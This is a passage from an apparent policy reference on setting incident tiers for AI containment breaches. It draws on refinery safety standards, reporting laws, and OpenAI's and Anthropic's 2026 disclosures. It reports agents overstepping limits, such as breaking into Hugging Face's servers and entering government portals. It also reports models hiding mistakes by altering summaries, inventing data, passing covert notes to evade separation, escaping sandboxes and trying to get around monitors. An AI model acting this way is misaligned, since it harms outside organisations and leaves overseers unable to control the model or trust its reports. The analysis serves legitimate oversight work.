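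*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, Axios, 2026) reports that the agents reached limited private data and mentions no death or injury. Without a death or injury, the California triggers for model weights and loss of control don't apply, and the catastrophe trigger would require more than $1 billion in damage.

Deception is the remaining criterion, and whether the incident met it is less clear. An agent tried to hide its actions, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. But California would also have to find that the agent deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, that the test wasn't designed to elicit such behavior, and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A hacking test is not obviously designed to elicit deception, so another official could have decided that point differently. The catastrophic-risk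 requirement leaves even more room for disagreement.

Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable whether or not anyone is injured and however small the loss. A break-in at another company is such a breach. It is reportable even though the agents were in a test, because Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by either the development or the use of a model.

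GovAI points out that the EU notification rules do not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

The case is a reason for developers that set their own thresholds to use more than one kind of trigger. Refineries count both large releases and injuries, whereas California's law covers injuries but leaves out almost all breaches that hurt no one.

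### When the clock starts

Two laws with the same reporting deadline can give a developer different amounts of time if the period starts at different points. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident occurred. Under New York Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on the RAISE Act, the 72 hours began once the developer had determined that an incident occurred. The memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), predates the final amendments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but the law's list of definitions doesn't include that word.

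In a hypothetical case, thieves copy a model's weights and use them to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. The developer's staff have good reason to believe this on 4 March, and their investigators confirm it on 20 March. The reporting deadline would be 7 March in Illinois and 23 March under the rule in Hochul's memo. In California it would be 19 March if a reasonable belief counts as discovery, or 4 April if discovery requires confirmation.

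Developers face no penalty under these deadlines for noticing an incident late. In a case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before detection, so a deadline that runs from discovery would have done little to shorten it.

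### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with reports on six cases. It defines misalignment as behavior that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. A case can qualify even if nobody is hurt, and the framework covers training and testing as well as products.

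Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to make it public. They assign the case to one of three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
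| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed deadline |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but it may have to withhold details because of security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations. Fried and Sabin reported that employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

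The tracks sort cases by how much investigation they need, not by how serious they are. If an agent deleted a customer's database but left a complete record of every step, OpenAI could publish the case within six business days. A harmless upload to another company's server might take longer because the server's owner would have to be involved. A developer that used these tracks as tiers would therefore be measuring how complex its investigations are.

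The most serious cases may be the slowest to be reported. OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as its most severe of this kind and said the case would have gone on the larger-investigation track. Using the slower track is defensible because another company's systems were involved and early details could have helped other attackers. But a fixed deadline for a short first notice would have ensured a timely public record without forcing OpenAI to release details too soon. The EU Code works this way, with a quick initial report followed by updates.

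The framework also differs in scope from a count of containment breaches. A model that invents missing data to hide a mistake is misaligned but may not have crossed any boundary, while an outsider who steals weights breaches containment without any misbehavior by the model. OpenAI warned readers not to treat its six reports as evidence of how often misalignment occurs. That warning is sound because the company decides which cases to publish.

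For now, OpenAI's scheme is voluntary and the company runs it alone. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief two days after OpenAI's announcement. It argues that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers, which suggests that the mandatory regimes have gaps. Its seven recommendations to policymakers are:

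1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that investigators can trace an action to a particular agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
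7. Require developers to plan fixes for failures, check that they carry out those plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on near misses would change the laws most. It would go further than the refinery standard, which leaves publication of Tier 3 counts optional. Companies with good monitoring find more near misses, so a legal duty to report every one would fall most heavily on them. A law could reduce that burden by requiring reports only of near misses above a stated severity, such as an agent gaining working access to an outside company's system before staff stopped it. That example is not from GovAI's proposal.

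The second recommendation partly restates existing law. California and Illinois already ask whether an incident involved internal use, and their definitions aren't limited to released models. But few incidents in training or testing are likely to cause the injuries that most triggers require, so extending the laws to more settings would achieve little without lower thresholds.

The proposals on attribution and data preservation address agents whose actions leave incomplete records. The October guidance already advises companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyze root causes, but it does not require them to.

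### The legal risk of a candid report

A good incident report covers which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. So a company's lawyers might advise it to write as little as the law allows, or to conclude that an unclear event wasn't an incident.

The state laws offer limited protection to developers that report incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but the state can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. Illinois has a similar exemption but sends each report to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for civil penalties under its act. Those penalties can reach $1 million for a large developer's first violation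 and $3 million for later ones, and failing to report is a violation. The Illinois act therefore gives large developers a reason to file reports but little reason to be candid in them.

The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to data breach reports, which don't automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

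A safe harbor would go further. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argued for one before GovAI did, proposing to protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers could pay money up front and get it back in installments as long as they participated in good faith.

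The main objection to a safe harbor is that a careless company could use it to escape responsibility for the harm it caused. That could happen if the law excuses the underlying conduct, because a developer could then gain immunity by confessing promptly. If the law only keeps the report out of court, victims can still sue over the event using other evidence. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense because officials could see whether the protection produces franker reports before they make it permanent.

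### What the White House has required

The federal government has asked for more than the states have, with fewer definitions. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to "immediately disclose" incidents with their models and to repair any damage without delay. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The next day, the agencies published their voluntary guidance, which includes channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, NSA and CISA.

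When Hoefer described these steps on 3 November, the reporting process was still being designed. The federal demand for immediate disclosure had no published threshold comparable to California's four triggers, so developers can't yet use it to define a serious event. "Immediately" is also hard to apply without a rule for when the reporting period starts.

A finished federal process could also affect the state laws. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer may then choose to follow that document instead of the state's rules. A developer that does so violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard, even if that standard is otherwise voluntary. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal document must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident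 reporting.

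## Setting the Tier 1 and Tier 2 thresholds

California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their law's reporting threshold, so a developer that wants its Tier 1 to include such events has to write its own criteria. It can borrow the refinery pattern, in which any one of several triggers puts an event in a tier. Wording each trigger is harder, because different trained people who measure the same event should get the same result, a quality CCPS calls repeatability.

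### Four disclosures from 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They ran commands on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used an account belonging to a customer of another company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

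Agents also gained administrator rights inside OpenAI's own network. They had these rights on an internal software service from 26 June and on a research cluster on 19 July.

Anthropic found three incidents of its own in late July, the earliest dating from April. In each, a model taking a hacking test entered the systems of a real organization. The details come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

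- In four runs of one test, a model took credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Another model published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
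- A third model got into one company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic notified the organizations on 27 July. The two that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and got past its access restrictions. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September and said it had found no sign of access to patient records, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

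In the mildest of the four cases, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site, 19 in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August applications to 2025, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to 2026.

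### Harm, breach or either

Neither company has reported an injury from these incidents. If Tier 1 covered only events that injure someone, its count would have stayed at zero while agents got into the systems of at least five outside organizations. Injuries are easy to explain to the public and hard for a company to dispute, but harm can go unnoticed, as it did at the two organizations that learned of the intrusions from Anthropic.

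If the breach itself is the trigger, the developer can often find the evidence in its own logs without waiting for a victim to complain. But breaches range from submitting a stray web form to taking control of another company's servers. If Tier 1 included them all, readers could tell little about a breach's severity from its tier. Some breaches also look trivial when they happen but do serious damage later. For example, a false tip to the police could get an innocent person arrested.

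The refineries avoid both problems by using a mix of triggers. Injury and cost triggers catch serious harm whatever its cause, and breach triggers catch dangerous access even when it hurt nobody.

The cause of an event should not affect its tier. Anthropic first judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that by September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and had also named two faults in the models' reasoning: recklessness and a tendency to read evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. If tiers depended on cause, the same events could have changed tiers within two months.

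### What could replace the threshold quantity

The number of outside systems entered is the closest equivalent to the mass of a chemical release. But people can disagree about what counts as one system. The Hugging Face breach could be counted as 41 servers, several clusters of machines, or one company. Organizations are easier to count because they have names and legal identities. Counting an agent's actions works badly because the total can be large even when only one organization is breached. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the one intrusion. In another case, one of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets and got into a single company.

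Privileges are a better measure of danger because a person or agent with administrator rights can change or delete almost anything on a machine, and computers usually record who holds those rights. But full control of a disposable test computer matters much less than full control of a server that customers rely on, so a criterion based on privileges has to specify whose machine it is and what it does.

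A developer can count exposed records once it defines a record, for instance as one database row, one file or one message. The count does not reflect how sensitive each record is. Limiting it to private records helps, but a home address and a medical diagnosis would still count equally.

For model weights, the natural threshold is one complete copy, because whoever has one can make more. The drawback is that the theft of an old, weak model counts the same as the theft of the company's best one.

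Time outside containment has limited use as a threshold. API measures a chemical release from its start to its end, even if a crew contained the material earlier, and a developer could time an agent's activity the same way. More time gives an agent more opportunities, but an agent can also do a lot in a few hours. Anthropic's package reached 15 systems in about an hour, so a one-day threshold would have missed it. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one compromised machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

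The number of agents gives some indication of coordination, which made the Hugging Face breach worse. OpenAI found that its agents had shared discoveries and pooled computing power across tests that should have been separate. But developers may count agents differently, since an agent can hand parts of its task to helpers. One agent with administrator rights can also do more damage than fifty without them. Both the number of agents and the time are worth recording for each event, but neither makes a good threshold.

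A developer also has to decide what counts as one event. If each run were one event, Anthropic's database case would count as four. A better rule is to group everything one run did with anything other runs did to the same outside organization within 30 days. Under that rule, the Hugging Face intrusion counts as one event and the visa applications count as two, whichever year the August batch belongs to.

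### Luck and the victim's defenses

Whether a vapor cloud kills anyone can depend on luck, such as whether a truck is idling nearby and ignites it. Luck also affects how much harm an AI agent causes. The malicious package ran on 15 systems because they happened to install it during the hour it was available.

One way to keep luck from affecting an event's tier is to grade the event by the worst outcome it could plausibly have had. Managers would then take a narrow escape as seriously as a disaster with the same cause. But two assessors could easily imagine different outcomes for the Hugging Face breach. One might consider only the data the agents copied, while the other might picture them tampering with software that thousands of companies download. A company could also choose whichever scenario suited it.

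Grading by actual harm relies on facts that are easier to check, but serious events are so rare that a year could look good or bad by chance.

Basing the thresholds on access is a reasonable compromise. If an agent gained administrator rights over a server, that is a fact about the event, whatever the agent did with them. Luck still has some effect on the classification, because a malicious package gives the agent no access if nobody installs it.

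An event should arguably count even if the victim stopped it. The software library's security systems removed Anthropic's package, and a spam filter caught another Anthropic model's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police before any investigator saw it. A developer might classify these events as near misses because they did little or no damage, but in both cases the developer's own safeguards had already failed, and the next organization may have weaker defenses.

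At a refinery, a leak that a dike catches still counts as a loss of containment, but CCPS gives severity points only for the amount that gets past the dike. A developer can similarly classify an event by how far the agent got before it was stopped. If an agent attacks a website but fails to get in, the event goes in Tier 3, with the other small releases and close calls.

### A first set of criteria

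The criteria below are illustrations written for this reference, and no company or standards body has adopted them. An event qualifies for a tier if it meets any one of that tier's triggers, but an event that meets a Tier 1 trigger is counted only in Tier 1. The criteria apply to containment breaches in testing as well as in products. A private record is a database row, file or message that its owner has not made available to the public, whether free or for a fee.

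| Trigger | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Death or hospital admission | Any other injury that needs treatment beyond first aid |
| Cost to outsiders of investigation and repair | $100,000 or more | $2,500 or more, but below $100,000 |
| Weights of a model that the developer keeps closed | A complete copy on a machine that neither the developer nor an approved partner controls | A complete copy on an unapproved machine that one of them controls |
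| Another organization's systems | An agent gets past a login, fee or other access control without permission | No trigger |
| Outsiders' private records | An agent gains access to 100 or more | An agent gains access to 1 to 99 |
| The developer's own systems | An agent gains unapproved administrator rights over machines that store closed weights or monitor agents | An agent gains unapproved administrator rights over any other machine outside its task |

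The dollar amounts come from the refinery standard, which applies them to fire damage. They are low for a technology company, but they give a fixed starting point, and victims can document their costs. The threshold of 100 records is arbitrary. A developer could defend 50 or 500 equally well, as long as it chose the number before knowing the year's results.

The last row covers events with no outside victim. An agent that controls the machines holding the weights could copy them, and one that controls its own monitoring could hide what it does next. Both cases go in Tier 1 even if the agent didn't copy the weights or hide anything.

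### Two unwelcome answers

Under the first table, the Hugging Face breach and all three of Anthropic's July incidents are Tier 1. The Medicare case is also Tier 1, because the agent got past the portal's restrictions. It is hard to justify putting that case, which involved a statistics portal and no sign of access to patient records, in the same tier as taking control of another company's servers.

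Milder cases would also fall into Tier 1 and would soon outnumber serious intrusions there. An OpenAI agent used login credentials it had found online to retrieve public Census Bureau data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. An Anthropic model working on an internal statistics project obtained Georgia voter totals that normally require a fee, according to CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*. The model did not reach individual voter records.

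The first table has the opposite problem with the visa applications, which it doesn't count at all. Anyone can fill in the State Department's form, so the model bypassed no access control, and there is no report of an injury or a cost. Yet *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that this was one of the cases that led the White House to demand immediate disclosure. The table also misses the false police tip, although a made-up witness report could harm a real person.

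One revision deals with both problems. It divides entry into outside systems by what the agent could do once inside, and it adds a row for unassigned submissions to public authorities:

| Trigger | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Another organization's systems (replaces the earlier row) | An agent runs its own code there or gains administrator rights, without permission | An agent gets past a login, fee or other access control in any other way, without permission |
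| Government bodies and emergency services (new row) | No trigger | An agent submits a form, report or message that its task did not call for |

The new row covers only submissions to public authorities because they may act on what they receive, for instance by opening an investigation. Without that limit, every misdirected email would be a Tier 2 event. A submission that leads to a death or hospital admission, or costs outsiders $100,000 or more, is a Tier 1 event under the first two rows.

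The results now look more sensible:

| Event | First table | Revised table |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Anthropic: database with several hundred rows | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Anthropic: package that ran on 15 systems | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Anthropic: one company's application | Tier 1 | Tier 1 or Tier 2 |
| Medicare portal | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Census Bureau data | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
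| Georgia voter totals | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Visa applications | Not counted | Tier 2 |
| False police tip | Not counted | Tier 2 |

The application case remains uncertain because Anthropic did not report what rights the model had once inside or how many private records it could reach. Anthropic could settle the question from its logs, which outsiders can't see. A developer that publishes tiers should therefore also publish the facts behind each one.

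OpenAI would disagree with at least one of these results, since it said that none of its agents' interactions with US government websites amounted to a breach. The Census Bureau data was public, but Tier 2 seems right because the agent used a login that nobody had given it, and the same behavior on another website could expose private information. The Georgia case is closer to the threshold. A rule could exempt data that the owner sells to anyone, but then the access row would also exclude an agent that took an entire subscription database.

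Tier 2 could still include many incidents. Qazinform's *OpenAI agents accessed US government sites* reported that OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties whose security controls its agents may have bypassed or whose services they affected. A failed attack on an Education Department website, which the security firm Transluce attributed to an OpenAI agent, would go in Tier 3.

The revised table also conflicts with one of Anthropic's judgments. Portfolio's *Vízumokat igényelt és gyilkossági ügyet kreált az AI, azonnal közbelép a Trump-adminisztráció* (2026) reports that the company said in its October disclosure that some models had run commands on outside servers during tests, with slight consequences. Anthropic also said that its wider search had found nothing as severe as the July incidents. If the servers' owners had not given permission, these cases are Tier 1 under the revised criteria.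 That classification is harsh but defensible, since an agent that can run commands on someone else's server can often do much more than it did. A severity score can record the difference in consequences.

### Severity weighting within Tier 1

The refinery standard has required severity points for Tier 1 events since 2021, and the points rise in threefold steps. On CCPS's scale, a release of one to three times the threshold quantity scores 1 point, three to nine times scores 3, nine to 27 times scores 9, and anything larger scores 27.

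A developer could apply the same steps to outside machines and private records. The bands below are another illustration, and they give no points for amounts below the lowest band:

| Points | Outside machines where an agent ran code or had administrator rights | Private records within an agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 100–299 |
| 3 | 3–8 | 300–899 |
| 9 | 9–26 | 900–2,699 |
| 27 | 27 or more | 2,700 or more |

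Injuries and costs could keep their CCPS point values. For example, the death of an outsider scores 27 points, and damage of $1 million to $10 million scores 3.

The Hugging Face breach scores 27 points for machines alone, based on 41 servers. It could score up to 27 more for private records, depending on how many files the four repositories held. Anthropic's package scores 9 for its 15 systems. The database case scores 1 or 3 for records, depending on what "several hundred" means, plus a few points if the model also ran code on the company's machines. A model running a harmless command on one outside server would score 1.

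Anthropic described the database access as the most serious impact it had found, but the point scale ranks the package first. The number of machines doesn't show what each one was for, and at least one of the 15 was a scanner that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. A developer could give private records more weight, but any choice of weights involves a judgment about which harms matter more. The refinery scale has the same weakness. It assigns 27 points both to the deaths of several workers and to a fire that does $100 million of damage.

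Scores can also obscure how often things go wrong. One event on the scale of the Hugging Face breach scores at least as much as 27 minor ones, although 27 separate failures may be stronger evidence that a company is badly run. A developer should publish the number of Tier 1 events alongside their total score.

### Thresholds for more capable models

Fixed thresholds can't reflect that a small foothold is more dangerous when the agent that has it is more capable. An older model might get into one server and stop there, while a newer one might use that server to reach the rest of the company.

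Refineries set lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. A developer could likewise sort its models into capability classes and set lower thresholds for the stronger ones, such as 10 private records instead of 100. A chemical's toxicity stays the same from year to year and any laboratory can measure it, but each developer would assess its own models and would have a reason to put a borderline model in the weaker class.

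Changing thresholds also makes trends hard to interpret. In 2021 CCPS and API moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases out of Tier 1 because these releases had tended to do less damage than toxic or flammable ones. CCPS acknowledged that this might reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amounts released. If an AI developer raised its threshold from 100 to 1,000 records, its Tier 1 count could also fall without any improvement in containment.

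A fixed threshold is probably better for now, with the model's name and capability level recorded next to each event. Readers could then see whether stronger models were causing more events. When a threshold has to change, the developer can count at least one past year under both the old and new rules. The injury triggers don't need this treatment, since a death is equally serious whichever model caused it.

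### Events that no row describes

Thresholds written in response to known incidents may miss new kinds of events. The criteria above are open to this objection, since they include the row on public authorities only because of two Anthropic cases.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a threshold table can miss important events. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service, though they were supposed to work separately. They used logins that OpenAI had given them and at first had no administrator rights. Nobody was hurt and no outsider's system was involved, so the notes would not have met any Tier 1 or Tier 2 trigger. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that such message boards were "at the heart of this incident."

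Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

The usual reply is that the triggers for injury, cost and stolen weights apply regardless of what caused the event. New behavior that has caused no damage can go into Tier 3, where a company has more freedom to decide what to count, and a later edition can add a row for the behavior if it recurs. API has revised its refinery standard twice since 2010.

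This reply is only partly convincing. A new kind of accident meets the injury and cost triggers only after it has hurt someone or caused a financial loss, and a company may keep its Tier 3 figures private. A row for "any other serious event" would fill the gap, but people would often disagree about which events belonged in it.

A separate list would distort the count less. Staff would add any event they considered serious that met no trigger, and the company would publish the number of entries each year with a line on each. Reviewers could then decide which events needed a new row. The list would depend on staff recognizing that an event mattered. An internal team at OpenAI saw some of the message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not understand its significance.

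## Counting near misses and demands on safeguards

OpenAI's agents left notes for one another for weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and no Tier 1 or Tier 2 trigger would have recorded this behavior. Such events belong in Tier 3. They are more common than serious releases, so a developer can learn from them sooner, but they are also much harder to count consistently.

### How a plant counts

Plants count demands on a safeguard whether or not it works. When pressure reaches a relief valve's set point, the event counts toward Tier 3 whether the valve opens or sticks shut, as long as the result stays below Tier 2. For mechanical shutdown systems, CCPS counts only demands that come from a valid signal. It excludes shutdowns that only protect the machine, since they don't prevent a release.

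A plant has a narrow operating range that keeps the product within specification and a wider range that keeps the process safe. CCPS's examples of excursions include readings that leave the narrow range but stay within the wide one, so a plant can start counting them well before the process becomes unsafe.

Failed inspections can involve worn pipes, relief valves that fail on a test bench, defective gas detectors, or bypasses that somebody forgot to switch off. In one of CCPS's examples, a crew replacing a rupture disk, a plate designed to burst under high pressure, finds the shipping cover still on it. Nothing had gone wrong yet, but the disk might not have worked when needed.

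### Counterparts for an AI developer

The counterparts below are illustrations, like the Tier 1 and Tier 2 criteria, and come from no published standard.

| What a plant counts | AI counterpart | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A relief valve opens | A safeguard blocks an action at a boundary | A network filter refuses an agent's connection to a customer database outside its task |
| A shutdown system trips | An automatic halt | Monitoring software stops a run after the agent tries to switch off its own logs |
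| An excursion | Activity passes a preset warning level but stays inside the boundary | An agent may start up to 50 helper agents, the warning level is 20, and it starts 30 |
| A failed inspection | A test result falls beyond a preset limit | A monitor misses 12 of 100 planted violations, and the limit is 5 |
| A release below Tier 2 | A containment breach that meets no Tier 1 or Tier 2 trigger | An agent uploads a harmless file to a public website without permission |

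One event can involve several of these. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training contacted an outside chatbot that network filters should have blocked. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic halt failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

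On those facts, the case is a single Tier 3 event. The chatbot was public, and there is no report of an injury, a cost or exposed records. But the event placed demands on four safeguards. The filter and the automatic halt failed, while the monitor and the engineers worked. A developer should therefore count events separately from demands on each safeguard, and record whether the safeguard worked each time.

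OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after this incident, although the incident would rank below the visa applications in a tier table. The pause fits CCPS's advice to base the depth of a near-miss investigation on what could have happened as well as what did.

### Tests, repeats and false alarms

A plant doesn't record a demand when a crew tests a relief valve by raising the pressure until the valve opens, because the crew created the pressure on purpose. An adversarial test of an AI model, in which testers try to make it misbehave, is similar. A sensible rule would add a planned challenge to the Tier 3 count only if the safeguard fails, and then as one failed inspection. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 are an example. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that the model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of runs. But these were adversarial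 experiments, and the model could not solve the tasks without escaping. Counting these test results as demands would penalize Anthropic for running the experiment.

The rule needs one exception, for agents that go beyond the test. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, but nobody had planned for them to attack that company. The test plan should therefore list the safeguards that testers expect the agent to challenge, so that a challenge to any other safeguard counts as a real demand.

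This exception applies to the 19 unauthorized actions in the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs. They occurred during a test but took place in the real world, so they are breaches rather than test results. If the institute had left every safeguard on, some of the 19 might have been blocked and counted in Tier 3, so each record should include which safeguards were running. CCPS lists a process upset as a near miss in its own right if it happens while a safety device is bypassed.

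A single run can also trigger the same safeguard many times. If an agent requests a forbidden address 400 times, the filter's log has 400 entries for one problem. A developer could count each safeguard once per run and record the number of triggers separately. For runs that last days, the developer could start a new count every 24 hours. The grouping rule for Tier 1 and Tier 2 treats several runs as one event if they affect the same outside organization within 30 days. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Under the grouping rule, all the posts within any 30-day period would be one event.

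The plants count only valid signals, and AI developers can use the same rule to exclude false alarms. An alert counts as a demand only when a reviewer confirms that the agent did, or tried to do, what the safeguard exists to stop. The developer should still count false alarms separately, because staff who see too many may start to ignore real ones. It should also report unreviewed alerts separately. Otherwise, a company with a large backlog would look safer than one that reviews its alerts promptly.

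Separating tests from real demands can change a count substantially. AI News reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and went to human reviewers, and that none reached the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff, so the number of real demands must be lower, perhaps much lower.

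Even a confirmed block can be trivial. A coding agent may request a harmless web page that isn't on its approved list, and a strict filter could produce thousands of such blocks a day. CCPS counts only events with a reasonable potential for serious harm. To avoid arguing over every block, a developer could list in advance the safeguards whose activation always counts, such as those around model weights, monitoring systems and outside networks.

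In an invented month, a developer's listed safeguards log 1,000 triggers:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Triggers in the log | 1,000 |
| Minus triggers from planned tests | 620 |
| Minus false alarms | 130 |
| Real triggers left | 250 |
| Runs that produced them | 40 |
| Minus runs that became Tier 2 events | 2 |
| Plus safeguards that failed a planned test | 3 |
| Tier 3 events | 41 |

If five of the 40 runs triggered two safeguards each and the other 35 triggered one each, the developer would also record 45 demands. Another company could report 1,000 incidents from the same log.

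### What the published cases add up to

Most of the six cases that OpenAI released with its disclosure framework belong in Tier 3. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes all six. The right-hand column applies this reference's illustrative criteria.

| What happened | Likely tier |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own task summaries to disregard its normal constraints | Tier 3 |
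| During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries to hide mistakes or misbehavior from users | Tier 3 if monitors rely on the summaries, otherwise not counted |
| A model used exposed access keys without permission, then made up the earnings figures it couldn't find | Tier 2 |
| A model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source on lake sizes | Tier 3 |
| Models used a software repository as a message board | Tier 3 |
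| Agents limited to local files shared them through a public file-hosting site | Tier 3 |

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reported that OpenAI found 27 altered summaries in the first case. These could count as anywhere from one event to 27, depending on how many runs produced them.

Incidents can also be discovered long after they happen, which complicates counts by date. OpenAI said in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it had observed all six behaviors in the previous six months, but Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* dates the earliest case to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice that case. Financial Express gives 25 May 2026 as the discovery date for at least three of the cases, which suggests that a single review may have found them. A chart by discovery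 date would show a spike in May even if the events had happened months apart. A developer should record both the event date and the discovery date, and revise its earlier totals when it finds an old event.

The six cases can't serve as a Tier 3 count. Besides OpenAI's warning about frequency, Global News notes that they were neither a complete list of known cases nor representative of the full range of severity. They also cover only things that models managed to do, and a Tier 3 count would have to include the attempts that safeguards stopped.

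A much larger number appeared ten days later. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included escapes from sandboxes, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitors. The sources knew of no real-world harm from most of them and said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

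This total mixes nearly everything that the counting rules separate. It includes successful and unsuccessful attempts, and incidents from both testing and real use. Some of the testing resembled deliberate attempts to provoke misbehavior, but the sources did not say how much, or whether an incident meant a run, an action or an alert. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills, so even a low rate of misbehavior would produce a large total. For example, 20,000 incidents would be 5% of 400,000 runs but only 0.5% of 4 million. The report is good evidence that the companies have many incidents to sort through, but little evidence of how dangerous their models are.

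### Rating jailbreaks

Safeguards against misuse need their own count because users are the ones challenging them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a Jailbreak Rating Framework for grading techniques that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

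The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | Gives abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for only one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
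| Ease of discovery | Takes very large spending, special access or specialized infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

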